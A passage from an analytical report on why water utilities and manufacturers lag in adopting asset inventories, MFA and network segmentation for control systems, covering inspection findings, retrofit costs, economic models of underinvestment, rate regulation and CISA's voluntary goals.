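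A clean scan is also weak evidence that an operator has the controls in place, because a PLC that does not appear in the scan may still share a network with the billing clerk's PC.

### What the EPA found at water systems

Water is the only sector in which a federal agency has recently published findings from its own inspections. In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the Safe Drinking Water Act. The law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan. Many of the violations were for missing parts of those documents, so the 70% figure does not measure how many systems lack MFA or a firewall.

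The inspectors also found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by the whole staff, and former employees who still had access. The EPA did not say how common each of these problems was. The example town, with 3,000 people, is below the law's population threshold, so the EPA would not have inspected it for this purpose.

The EPA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, used a different method later in 2024. Its staff examined 1,062 drinking water systems from the outside, without trying to break in, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9%), which together served about 26.6 million people. But the 1,062 systems served 193 million people, or about 180,000 each on average, so they were mostly large utilities with more money and staff than the towns that had to run their pumps by hand in July.

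### Manufacturers and small operators

Manufacturers are among the main targets of the attackers who wrote scripts against Siemens controllers, but there is very little data on which security controls manufacturers have in place. SANS includes factories in its survey but does not break down its 2025 results by industry. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that only half of UK manufacturers had a plan for responding to a cyber incident. This suggests weak preparation, but the figure does not cover segmentation or MFA.

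Adoption figures by operator size are almost as scarce. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025) says that large, regulated organisations are progressing quickly while smaller or less regulated ones remain behind. This is plausible and consistent with the EPA's observations and the July attacks, but the report gives no adoption rates by size. Its closest figures are on compliance. Of the organisations with regulated sites, 26% reported a possible violation, and programmes covering fewer than ten sites accounted for nearly 40% of these. SANS does not say what share of all programmes are that small, so these figures do not show whether small programmes break the rules more often.

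CISA's report on the adoption of its voluntary goals covers only operators that signed up for the agency's scans, so it does not show how many operators overall have the controls in place.

### Which control lags most

Segmentation probably lags furthest behind. Forescout observed poor segmentation even after a generous allowance for misclassified control-room computers. In the 2025 SANS survey, 32% had recently started or expanded segmentation projects, compared with half for inventory tools and nearly half for remote access with MFA. The segmentation figure could be low because the others had already finished the work, but the networks Forescout analysed make that unlikely. Complete inventories are about as rare, although a partial list is still useful and operators are spending more on them. The gap seems widest at controllers and remote sites, and among small operators with no security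 staff.

This ranking rests on weak comparisons, because nobody has measured all three controls at the same operators. A better study would sample operators at random, including towns and small factories, inspect sites for undocumented modems, and test whether an office computer can reach a PLC. It would also cover integrators, because the surveys and scans described here don't measure how many plants depend on the same contractor.

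## Why the controls are hard to install in running plants

Operators have to add the three controls to plants that are already running, on equipment chosen years ago for other reasons. Some obstacles are technical, such as a PLC that cannot check who is sending it a command. Others come from contractors, thin staffing or neglected work. Regulators can set a deadline for neglected work, but they cannot make a PLC do something its hardware does not support.

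### Finding the equipment

In its inventory guide, CISA tells operators to begin by deciding who collects the data and who checks it, and to fill gaps in the data using integrators' agreements, manuals and maintenance records.

Modems are often the most poorly documented equipment. An integrator who wants to avoid driving to a pumping station can fit one in an afternoon, and the utility may see only a line on an invoice. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. A scan of the utility's own addresses misses a modem on the phone company's network, so the monthly bill for its SIM card may be the best evidence that it exists.

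CISA's ranking of what to record doesn't help much here because it gives high priority to a device's hostname and low priority to its main communication method, the field that would show a cellular link. A small utility would do better to record the communication method first.

Staff can list most of an office network by running a scanner that sends messages to every address and notes which devices respond. Older control equipment may malfunction when it receives unexpected messages. NIST has described a scan that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing through 180 degrees, and another, run to make an inventory, that froze a chip factory's control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. Many newer devices tolerate scanning, but operators with older ones have good reason not to try it while the plant is running.

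Passive monitoring is safer. A tool copies the traffic already on the network and lists the devices that appear in it. It misses any device that stays silent during the recording, and it needs a sensor at each remote site. Staff still have to drive out to the sites and open the cabinets, where they may also find radio links missing from the network diagram.

Checking for internet exposure is easier. Staff can look up a modem's address in an index such as Censys's without sending any new traffic to the PLC. But they may not know the address, because it may change and the integrator may be the only one who has it.

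An inventory takes a large operator a long time, but a small plant can finish one. EPA's *Water Sector Cybersecurity Program Case Study* (2023) describes a small wastewater system that automated all its mechanical operations in 2017 and treated an inventory as its first step in managing the new risks.

### Checking who is logging in

MFA is hard to add to equipment that uses Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common. A Modbus command contains a device address, a code for the action and the data it needs. It has no field for a name or password, so a PLC that uses Modbus carries out any correctly formed command that arrives.

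*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's NCSC with CISA, the FBI and other partners, advises operators to move to newer versions of Modbus and other protocols, which let devices verify each other cryptographically. Both devices have to support the new version, and a mismatch can stop them communicating. The NCSC also accepts that encryption may not be feasible in time-critical safety systems. Even where the upgrade works, it mainly proves which machine sent a command, and an intruder may be using that machine.

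The usual solution is to do the check at a gateway in the buffer network between IT and OT. Once the integrator has logged in, the gateway opens its own connection to the equipment, relays the integrator's work and keeps a record of it, so the PLC never receives a message directly from the internet. The NCSC adds that connections should start from inside the plant, so the firewall doesn't need an open port for incoming ones.

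This arrangement leaves the old PLC as it is, so "our controllers can't do MFA" is a weak reason for not requiring it for remote access. The gateway faces the internet, so a utility that never patches it has replaced an exposed PLC with an exposed login page, but staff can update the gateway without stopping the pumps.

Contractors are a separate difficulty because a plant with five of them can end up with five remote-access tools, each with its own accounts. The NCSC recommends one shared route through the buffer network, switched on only when needed. Whether a contractor has to use that route depends on the contract, and a utility whose contract has no security terms may have to pay for the change or wait for renewal.

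Control room staff on the same shift often share one account and leave the screen logged in because they need to respond to alarms within seconds. As a result, nobody can tell who changed a set point, and people who leave still know the password. Staff at the small wastewater system in the EPA case study have separate logins, so a small workforce can manage them. A reasonable compromise would be individual accounts with MFA for anyone who connects from outside, and a simpler login for people already inside a locked control room.

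MFA can also lock out authorised staff, for example when the on-call employee has no phone signal at a flooded pumping station or when the gateway fails. A spare hardware key kept in a safe solves the signal problem. If the gateway fails, staff need to know how to run the pumps from the switches beside them, which the FBI and the NCSC want operators to practise anyway.

### Dividing a network that grew as one

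Many plants have a flat network, in which every device can contact every other. At a medium-sized utility in another EPA case study, a vendor giving a presentation in the administrative building plugged a laptop into the network and commented on the brand of PLCs the utility used. The operations director decided that something had to change, and the utility began separating its IT and OT in phases.

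One reason to install a firewall in phases is that nobody has a full list of the connections the plant depends on. An engineer typically records traffic for several weeks, writes rules that allow what appeared, and sets the firewall to log what it would block before it blocks anything. The recording can miss a yearly calibration report or a standby server that starts only when the main one fails. Operators easily notice a blocked command because a pump doesn't start, but they don't notice a blocked alarm until they need it.

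How much harm a wrong rule does depends on where the firewall is:

| Position of the firewall | Effect of blocking something by mistake |
|---|---|
| Between the office and the control room | The billing clerk loses the flow figures, and the pumps keep running |
| Between the control server and the PLCs | Staff lose sight of the process, and the PLCs keep following their last settings |
| Between a sensor and its PLC | The control loop breaks, and a pump may stop or fail to stop |

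Engineers are right to be cautious about the inner boundaries, including the one Mathezer recommends between Levels 2 and 3. But this is a poor reason to leave the connection to the office network without a firewall, because attackers most often get in that way and a mistake there does little harm.

Rewiring the network or changing device addresses also interrupts communication, so the work has to wait for a planned outage. Water utilities can often arrange one because they store water. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that Braham's tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days. Staff at a plant like that could fill the tower, run the well by hand and change the network in a morning. A chemical plant with a continuous process has no such buffer and may wait a year or more for its next maintenance shutdown.

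### Equipment that outlives its software support

Patching can't close all the remaining gaps, because no fix exists for 42% of the flaws in US water equipment, the figure in Udinmwen's headline. That is a share of flaws, not of devices, and a flaw matters less if the attacker can't reach the device. The July intruders mostly needed a reachable PLC with a weak password or none.

The NCSC advises operators to treat unsupported equipment as untrusted and never to use it as a security control, so a plant should not rely on the password feature of a PLC whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Some equipment is out of date only because its owner has chosen not to install available updates, usually to avoid an interruption. The NCSC puts this equipment in the same category because an attacker can exploit both kinds.

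When a device can't support a safeguard, operators normally use a substitute, called a compensating control. They can put the old device on its own network segment behind a modern firewall, with a monitored gateway for anyone who maintains it. The NCSC considers this temporary and wants a date for replacing the device. The FBI suggests forecasting what will lose support in the next 12 months and reviewing the forecast every quarter. For a PLC that still works, the temporary arrangement could easily last ten years, because replacing the PLC requires a new program, tests and another outage.

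### Who does the work

Many small utilities have no obvious person to do this work. LevelBlue describes plants where one licensed operator handles sampling, maintenance, compliance and after-hours callouts, as well as OT security. In Governing's *How Simple Fixes Can Prevent Cyberattacks on Water Systems*, a technical-assistance manager points out that one operator in a rural area often runs several systems, so a weakness in that person's remote access can affect more than one town.

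Much of the best guidance is written for larger organisations. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Andrew Ginter, who works for the security vendor Waterfall, praises the NCSC's principles but notes that they address medium-sized to large industrial sites. The principles begin with a written business case and a named senior risk owner for each connection. In a town of 3,000 people, one operator may write the business case, own the risk and fit the modem.

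Small utilities can contract a security firm instead of hiring a full-time employee, as one did in a 2024 EPA case study. But an outside firm still needs someone at the utility who can say which connections matter and approve an outage.

Larger utilities may have enough staff but no department that takes responsibility for the work. IT staff may not know how a blocked message would affect a pump, and engineers may regard the network as IT's responsibility. In 2024, the EPA described a utility with 85,000 customers where nobody was in charge of cybersecurity and earlier efforts had stalled. The utility hired a full-time IT manager to oversee both its IT and plant systems.

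Contracting out can divide responsibility further. Alpena Township in Michigan, with about 9,100 residents, owns its water system. F&V Operations and Resource Management runs it, and UIS SCADA supplies the cloud platform that monitors it. After the attack of 27 July cut off remote monitoring, F&V reprogrammed PLCs at several sites, UIS proposed new modems, and the elected trustees had to decide whether to buy them.

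### Two wells, from exposed to protected

Suppose a small utility has two wells a few kilometres from its plant. Each has a PLC wired to an old cellular modem with a public IP address. The control server at the plant collects readings and sends commands through the modems, and the integrator also logs in through them.

Staff first need to find both modems, with their SIM cards and addresses, and look the addresses up in an index of exposed devices. Before taking the modems off the public internet, they need to find out what each pump does without the link. A well pump that gets the tank level over the cellular connection may stop, or keep pumping into a full tank. Two people can test this on an ordinary afternoon, one at the well and one at the tank, and then run the pumps by hand. Plymouth's crews did the same under pressure in July.

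The utility may be able to avoid weeks of manual operation by isolating the cellular link. The FBI lists several ways to do this, including a private access point name (APN), where the carrier puts the utility's SIM cards on a separate network that the public internet can't reach. Switching could take a call to the carrier and a change of settings, if the old modems support private APNs.

While the wells are offline, the integrator saves the program from each PLC and compares it with a known good copy. If they match, the integrator sets strong passwords and locks the PLC in run mode. The FBI insists on that order because locking the PLC first would leave in place anything an intruder had added.

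The integrator then fits modems with a built-in firewall that accept connections only from approved addresses. It also sets up a gateway at the plant, with MFA and individual accounts, for people who need to log in from outside. Staff add everything to the inventory and check the old addresses from outside.

The hours below are rough estimates for illustration. The prices reported from Michigan combine labour and equipment.

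| Step | Who | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the modems and their addresses | Utility | 4 |
| Test manual running and disconnect | Utility, two people | 8 |
| Check programs and set passwords | Integrator | 6 |
| Fit and test two new modems | Integrator 8, utility 4 | 12 |
| Set up the gateway with MFA | Integrator | 8 |
| Update the inventory and check from outside | Utility | 4 |
| Total | | 42 |

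The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves $14,495 water SCADA upgrade* (2026) gives the best price for the modems. The $14,495 covers 15 cellular modems with firewalls and approved-address limits, plus antennas, cables, programming and startup, or about $966 a site. Two sites would cost about $1,930 at that rate, though a smaller job may cost more per site. If the gateway costs $1,000 and the integrator charges $150 an hour for the other 14 hours, the whole job comes to about $5,000, plus 20 hours of the utility's own time. Topping's *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems* (2026) reports that Algonac, a Michigan city whose plant treats an average of 1.5 million gallons a day, approved $8,850 for similar modems.

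The utility's PLCs would still carry out any command from an approved address, so an intruder who took over the control server could stop the pumps. The office cable would need its own firewall. If the approved address belongs to an integrator's cloud platform, the utility also depends on that platform's security. This concern came up in Alpena, where F&V told officials that someone had hacked the UIS platform. UIS described an incident involving PLCs and the communications that support the platform, and Topping found no public evidence that UIS itself was compromised.

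### Technical limits and neglected fixes

Only two of the obstacles in this example are technical. The PLCs can't perform MFA, but the gateway largely makes up for this. Old modems may also be unable to run a firewall, as UIS told its customers in July, so Alpena could not simply change a setting. But a modem is much cheaper to replace than a PLC, and replacing it doesn't require a new control program.

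Utilities need remote access for maintenance and operations, as an expert says in WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT*, but a private network or a gateway can provide it without giving the PLC a public address. In most cases, then, an exposed PLC could have been fixed cheaply but wasn't, sometimes because nobody knew it was exposed.

Operators who know about the problem may still be slow to fix it. UIS sent Alpena its quote on 5 August. The Alpena News' *Alpena Township board tables SCADA upgrade after July cyberattack* (2026) reports that the trustees postponed the decision to gather more information, although F&V had warned that an intruder could change the pump settings at one booster station. The township clerk said the delay brought a visit from the FBI. The trustees approved the purchase on 28 September, nine weeks after the attack. If the utility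 with two wells unplugged its modems and waited nine weeks for new ones, an operator who spent two hours a day driving round to check the pumps would spend 126 hours in total, about six times the staff time needed for the repair.

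## Why operators spend too little on security

Alpena's trustees hesitated over modems that cost less than two dollars per resident. Some delays like this are careless, but an operator can also have sound financial reasons to spend less on security than the public would want. The operator pays the whole cost of a firewall or a gateway, while customers and other businesses bear part of the damage from an attack. Rate regulators, town councils and insurers also affect how much the operator can or wants to spend.

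### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard model of a security budget comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two University of Maryland professors who published it in 2002. An operator starts with a probability v that someone will break in during some period, such as a year. A break-in would cost the operator L dollars. If the operator spends z dollars on security, the probability falls to S(z). The operator should choose the z that makes this amount as large as possible:

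(v − S(z))L − z

The first part is the loss the operator can expect to avoid, and z is what it spends. The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, so the operator should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

An example needs a formula for S. A common choice is S(z) = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much a dollar achieves. Suppose v is 0.2 and a is 0.00005, so that the first $20,000 halves the probability from 20% to 10%. The best budget is then

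z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If a break-in would cost the operator $1 million, this gives about $43,000 as its best budget. If it would cost everyone affected a total of $5 million, including the operator's $1 million, the best budget for the whole group is about $121,000. The table adds a case in which AI triples the starting probability of a break-in. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Chance of a break-in with no spending | Loss counted | Best budget | Chance of a break-in afterwards |
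|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Operator's own, $1m | $43,000 | 6.3% |
| 20% | Everyone's, $5m | $121,000 | 2.8% |
| 60% | Operator's own, $1m | $90,000 | 11.0% |
| 60% | Everyone's, $5m | $225,000 | 4.9% |

At the 20% starting risk, raising the budget from $43,000 to $121,000 would prevent another $175,000 of expected losses. The operator would pay the full $78,000, but only $35,000 of the prevented losses would have been its own, so a manager who looks only at the operator's accounts would stop at $43,000. Other numbers would change the size of the shortfall, but the operator would still spend too little.

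When AI triples the risk, the gap grows from $78,000 to $135,000, though it shrinks slightly relative to the operator's budget, from 2.8 times to 2.5 times. The last column is more worrying, because an operator that follows the model exactly still has nearly twice the risk it had before, even after doubling its spending.

This result depends on the formula chosen for S. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model for managers, notes that the best budget does not always rise with vulnerability. In its example of an appliance maker, the best budget for protecting a database worth $100 million is $4 million if the chance of a breach is 60%, but less if it is 80%. The guide assumes that the first million does more good where protection is weakest, which is plausible for a PLC with no password. Attackers may also spend more themselves. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds responsive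 attackers to the model and finds that they make defences less effective and raise the best budget.

In the model, it is never best to stop every attack. For two broad families of formulas, the best budget is at most about 37% of the expected loss, vL, although researchers have since found formulas for which it is higher. The best budget can also be zero, as it is with the numbers above for an operator whose own loss would be under $100,000. Many of July's victims ran their pumps by hand for some hours and then recovered, and a utility that expects nothing worse might put its own loss below that threshold.

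The example probably underestimates how much the first steps reduce risk, though. It assumes the first $5,000 cuts risk by only a fifth, but the repair of two wells described earlier costs about that much, plus staff time, and takes both PLCs off the public internet. If $5,000 halved the risk, it would pay for itself for any operator that could lose more than $25,000. The model therefore explains why operators stop early better than it explains why so many never start.

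### Losses that fall on other people

The fivefold difference between the operator's loss and everyone's loss roughly matches the best measurement of a real attack. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that spread from a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that were hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It estimated that these companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the companies' own losses, so the total was about five times the direct victims' losses.

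Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the affected customers' own customers.

A more recent case gives a smaller ratio. Jaguar Land Rover, the British car maker, halted production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after an attack. DW reported an estimated cost to the UK economy of £1.9 billion, with more than 5,000 organisations affected. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the company was to bear over half of that cost, so the total was less than twice its own loss. With a ratio of two, the best budget for everyone in the example would be about $69,000 instead of $121,000. The right ratio for a given factory remains uncertain because one study measured the profits of customers around the world and the other measured losses to a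 single economy.

A manufacturer may also pay for some of the damage later by losing customers. After NotPetya, affected customers were more likely to find new suppliers and to stop buying from the companies whose supplies had failed. A household can't change its water utility, so a utility that leaves a town without pressure for a day keeps its customers. If the town owns the utility, the customers are also voters, so the council has some reason to consider their losses. It has less reason to consider the losses of a local food factory's buyers two states away.

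### When one operator's security depends on another's

Security spending is also worth less to an operator if intruders can still reach it through somebody else. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) develops this idea from airline security. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection before it destroyed Pan Am flight 103. Pan Am could not have stopped the bomb by inspecting its own passengers' bags more carefully.

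In their model, an operator has a probability p of a direct break-in, which would cost L. It also has an expected loss q from break-ins that arrive through other operators. Protection stops only the direct ones. If the operator can suffer the loss only once, protection is worth buying when it costs less than

p(L − q)

Suppose ten small utilities use the same integrator's platform for remote access. Each has a 20% chance of a direct break-in that would cost it $100,000, and each can prevent that break-in for $15,000. Each unprotected utility also adds a 5% chance that an intruder will reach any given one of the others through the platform.

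If none of the other nine has protection, the chance of an intruder arriving through at least one of them is about 37%, so q is about $37,000. Protection is then worth only $12,600 to the tenth utility, which reasonably refuses to pay $15,000 for it. If all nine have protection, q is zero, protection is worth $20,000, and the tenth utility buys it. Both outcomes are stable, but the first is much worse, because each utility can expect to lose about $50,000 when nobody invests and pays only $15,000 when everybody does.

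A regulator could move the group from one situation to the other without regulating all ten. If a rule required four utilities to invest, each of the remaining six would have five unprotected neighbours instead of nine. Protection would then be worth about $15,500 to each of them, and they would buy it voluntarily. Heal and Kunreuther call this effect tipping and prove that the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest. In this example, a regulator might do better by starting with the integrator, whose platform connects all ten.

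Tipping only works if a protected operator remains exposed to its neighbours. If a utility puts a firewall on the integrator's connection that stops every intruder, its neighbours' mistakes no longer affect it. This complete protection would be worth about $50,000 to the first utility that bought it but only $20,000 to the last, so each purchase makes the next less attractive. MFA on a utility's own logins is closer to partial protection, while segmentation that also covers the integrator's link is closer to complete protection. A utility that can't influence its neighbours should therefore prioritise that link.

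The NotPetya malware is an example of this mechanism between computers. Microsoft had already issued a patch for the main flaw it exploited, but the malware could infect an unpatched computer, collect its passwords and use them to enter patched ones. It is less certain that tipping would work among utilities, because Heal and Kunreuther proved their result mathematically but did not measure the effect.

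*The Adversarial Discount* cites network models in which operators may instead spend too much on security, because an attacker looking for the weakest target moves on to a neighbour when one operator improves its defences. These models fit a criminal choosing whom to extort better than they fit the July attacks, which were largely indiscriminate.

### State approval of rates

Most privately owned electricity and gas companies in the US can't raise prices to pay for a firewall without approval from a state commission. The commission usually sets prices in a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the company presents its costs and consumer groups can object. According to PowerLines (2026), which tracks US utility rates, companies have typically filed a rate case every two to five years, although requests have increased steadily since 2021.

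A company that starts spending an extra $121,000 a year just after one rate case, and waits three years for the next, could have to absorb $363,000 in the meantime. Some states shorten the wait with riders, which are separate charges that can change between rate cases. In a memo to Kansas regulators, PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, lists riders among several methods of recovering costs that vary by state.

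The commission may also refuse part of the request. PowerLines found that commissions approved 58% of the total costs utilities requested in 2023 and 2024, though they seldom rejected a request outright. That figure covers every kind of cost, so it doesn't show that commissions cut security spending in particular, but it gives a finance department reason to expect less than it asks for.

Commissioners find security spending hard to judge. Their national association, NARUC, said in a paper that they must decide whether spending is "insufficient or excessive" while keeping electricity affordable (quoted in Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, *Utilities need to invest more in smart grid cybersecurity, regulators warn*). NARUC has since written a manual to help them judge whether spending is prudent, but the difficulty remains. Its agenda for a September 2026 course, *Cybersecurity Training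 for State Regulatory Commissions* (2026), included "cybersecurity cost recovery challenges".

In April 2023, following an order from Congress, FERC encouraged utilities to spend more on security by allowing them to treat voluntary security spending as an asset. Under FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a utility recovers the cost from customers over at most five years and earns a return on the unrecovered part. By September 2024 no utility had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024).

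The law firm's main explanation is that the return is too small. On a $2 million project recovered evenly over five years, a 10% return would be about $500,000. Much of that only compensates the utility for waiting for its money, and if a customer group objected, the legal fees for a hearing could exceed the benefit. The American Public Power Association reported that FERC had proposed adding two percentage points to the return but dropped this bonus from the final rule. The bonus would have added roughly $100,000 on the same project.

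The rule also did little to encourage basic controls. FERC approved only two kinds of spending in advance, on a programme for sharing threat information and on monitoring inside the utility's network. A utility that wanted the incentive for segmentation or an inventory would have to justify it individually. The incentive excludes anything the law already requires, and it ends if the investment becomes mandatory.

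A mandate can also solve the cost-recovery problem, because a commission would struggle to call a legally required cost imprudent. Some commissions are moving towards requirements of their own. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission voted 5–0 in June 2026 to propose stronger cybersecurity rules for the utilities it regulates (*PUC Advances Proposed Cybersecurity Regulations for Pennsylvania Utilities*, 2026).

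### Small towns and their customers

Towns that own their water systems usually set the rates themselves, so they rarely have to wait for a state commission to approve an increase, but they do have to answer to their customers. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes small utilities, which make up most of the country's approximately 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers, as having very small budgets and price-sensitive customers.

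Security costs more per household in small towns because a gateway costs about the same for 3,000 people as for 100,000. At 2.5 people per household, the $43,000 budget comes to about $36 per household in the small town and about $1 in the city. A council that has just raised rates to replace a leaking main may well decide that $36 is too much.

The first repairs are far cheaper. Fixing the two wells would cost that town about $4 per household. Price sensitivity is therefore a good explanation for why a town has no network monitoring service, but a poor one for why nobody has disconnected a modem. Willson's description comes from reporting, not from a study of municipal accounts, so it cannot show how many towns rejected a repair because of its cost.

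### Losses that boards have not seen

The Gordon-Loeb calculation uses the operator's own estimate of the probability of a break-in, which may be wrong. If the board of the operator with $1 million at stake thinks the risk is 2% a year when it is really 20%, the formula recommends spending nothing. The board can easily make that mistake, because an operator with a 20% risk has about a one in three chance of going five years without a break-in and would then see no obvious reason for a larger budget.

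Crosignani and colleagues provide some evidence that people learn from damage, since they describe NotPetya as a "wake-up call" for the customers that changed suppliers. But they studied the choice of suppliers, not security budgets, and these customers learned after billions of dollars in losses.

Seeing an attack may also lead a board to underestimate the loss from the next one. A council whose staff restored the pumps in 90 minutes could conclude that a break-in costs very little. But the next intruder may change an alarm setting instead of a password, as the spring campaign showed, and a board that budgets for the mild attack it remembers will set L far too low.

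### Insurance as an incentive

Many officials have hoped that insurers would correct some of these mistakes. In a statement quoted in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), the US Department of Homeland Security argued that a strong insurance market could reduce the number of successful attacks, because insurers would offer more cover to operators that adopt preventive measures and base premiums on how well each operator protects itself.

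In the Gordon-Loeb example, suppose an insurer covers 80% of the operator's $1 million loss and charges every customer the same premium. The operator then stands to lose only $200,000, and its best security budget falls from $43,000 to about $8,000. If the premium instead falls in step with the risk, each dollar spent on security saves the operator as much as it did without insurance, and the best budget returns to $43,000.

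Insurance priced this way removes the temptation to neglect security, but it does not narrow the gap between $43,000 and $121,000. If a restaurant closes during a boil-water notice, neither the insurer nor the operator pays for its losses unless a court or the policy makes one of them liable. Covering third-party claims would raise the security budget because the insurer would have to price in a larger loss.

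The insurer also needs to know how well the plant is protected, which is difficult if the utility itself doesn't know about a modem at its pumping station. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* adds that attackers react to the security investments of whole groups of firms, so prices based on past attacks may not fit future ones. Insurers can still help in other ways, for instance by collecting claims data that show which controls work.

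### Money and skill as the main obstacle

Many people who work with small utilities would say this account overstates the role of incentives. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican senator who chairs the committee responsible for water systems, told Willson that utilities lack the capacity to deal with cyberattacks and "don't know what to ask for". In her view, they need more resources, and penalties would not help much.

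The lone operator at a small utility may want a gateway but have no time to choose one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts that a breach may cost an organisation less than preventing it, but also warns that a shortage of skilled people could leave extra money with "nowhere to go". Its example is Equifax, a large credit-reporting company, which had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when attackers broke in and still had not reached several of the plan's main objectives. The paper predicts that AI will help defenders too, but organisations that are already behind may need months or longer to put the new tools to use.

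Lack of capacity doesn't explain every case. Some of the large water systems that the EPA's inspector general examined had serious weaknesses, even though they had more money and staff than small-town systems. Colonial Pipeline could have afforded MFA, or someone to close an unused account. At operators like these, the likelier explanation is that nobody had a strong enough reason to look for the problems.

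The model can represent both explanations, since skill changes a, the effect of each dollar, and incentives change L, the amount at stake. If the operator with $1 million at stake has no expert staff and each dollar achieves only a fifth as much, its best budget is still about $41,000, almost the same as a skilled operator's. But its remaining risk is 14%, compared with 6.3% for the skilled operator. With only $400,000 at stake, the operator without expert staff would spend nothing, while a skilled one would spend $20,000.

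This suggests different remedies for different operators. A fine or a lawsuit raises L, which should work well on a large company that can hire people. For a town with one operator, grants, free services or a shared specialist can raise a. Both approaches have limits, because a free service helps only if the town signs up for it, and even a large fine does not give the operator the skills to configure a firewall.

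## CISA's voluntary performance goals

A town that doesn't know what to ask for can start with the Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs), CISA's free list of baseline practices. *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, traces the goals to a 2021 presidential memorandum on control system security. CISA published the first edition in October 2022 and version 2.0 in December 2025. Most of the evidence on whether operators follow the list comes from CISA's free scans of their public internet addresses.

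### How CISA chooses the goals

CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025) includes only practices that reduce the risk from threats common to many sectors, are easy to define, and are simple and cheap enough for a small organisation. Keeping internet-facing systems free of flaws that attackers already exploit meets these criteria. Zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, even from users already inside it, does not yet meet them because CISA expects many small organisations to struggle with it.

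Each goal comes with a recommended action, the risk it addresses and ratings for cost, impact and ease. An operator works through a checklist, marks what it already does, picks the gaps to close first and repeats the exercise after 12 months. It can do the assessment alone or with help from a regional CISA adviser, and nobody audits the answers.

The ratings should help a small utility decide where to begin, but CISA rates 30 of the 34 goals in version 2.0 as high impact. It rates cost as a share of the organisation's annual security budget, and anything above 15% counts as high. A town that spends $2,000 a year on security would have to rate the $5,000 repair of two wells as high cost, and a town with no security budget can't use the scale. CISA also warns that the ratings apply mainly to IT.

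### What version 2.0 changed

The new edition has 34 goals, down from 38 in version 1.0.1. CISA added a group on governance, or how leaders oversee security. It also merged the OT-only goals into general ones, reasoning that a small organisation would rather read one list than two.

Version 1.0.1 of CISA's goals asked for a named person to be accountable for OT security specifically. It also recommended at least one "pizza party" a year to improve relations between IT and OT staff. Version 2.0 asks for documented roles and continuous collaboration between the two teams. This is convenient for a town where one person looks after everything, but a factory with a separate IT department could assign every role to its IT staff and consider the goal met. CISA lists the neglect of OT as the first problem it wanted the update to address.

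A new goal on managed service providers, companies that run a customer's systems remotely, is more relevant to small utilities. CISA recommends that contracts specify how and when the provider must report an incident affecting the customer. Such a clause could have helped Alpena Township when its two contractors gave different accounts of what had happened to the monitoring platform.

CISA also dropped three goals that operators rarely used or that overlapped with others. It says every original objective is still covered elsewhere, but one is missing. Version 1.0.1 advised buyers to prefer the more secure of two products of similar cost and function. CISA merged that goal into one on suppliers' reports of incidents and vulnerabilities and left out this advice.

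### What the goals ask for on the three controls

The earlier wording is in CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*. The two editions compare as follows.

| Control | Version 1.0.1 | Version 2.0 | Cost and ease in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Everything with an IP address, updated at least monthly | All hardware, software, data, facilities and staff, updated "regularly" | Low, moderate |
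| MFA in OT | Every account and system that people can reach remotely, including vendors' accounts | The same, and where MFA is unavailable, remove remote access and add segmentation | Moderate, moderate |
| Segmentation | Block every connection to OT unless a rule allows it, and pass necessary traffic through a monitored intermediary | Put routers between networks to create boundaries, and physically separate OT where applicable | High, complex |

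CISA made its MFA goal stricter. It previously gave no clear instruction to operators whose screens can't support MFA, and now it wants them to remove remote access to those screens. The goal also ranks MFA methods, with hardware keys and similar phishing-resistant logins at the top and text-message codes as a last resort.

The inventory goal now covers more but no longer calls for monthly updates. Monthly updates were probably unrealistic for a town with one operator, but they gave a manager something definite to check, whereas almost any operator can believe that it updates its list regularly.

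The segmentation goal lost the most in version 2.0. A router connects networks as well as separating them, so an intruder on the office side can send commands straight through it unless someone adds rules that block traffic. Version 1.0.1 made that blocking the default. Version 2.0 includes a similar idea under its goal on internet-facing devices, where CISA advises operators to allow only necessary communication between segments. The small utilities for which CISA shortened the list may miss it there.

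CISA also rates the goal on internet-facing devices as complex, meaning the work takes about a year and needs significant expertise. That may be fair for a large company with hundreds of websites, but Plymouth's crews disconnected their PLCs within a day.

### Free vulnerability scanning

An operator that enrols in the scanning service gives CISA its public internet addresses. CISA then scans those addresses for open services and known flaws and sends the operator a report. The operator needs no equipment or security staff to receive the report, but someone has to understand it.

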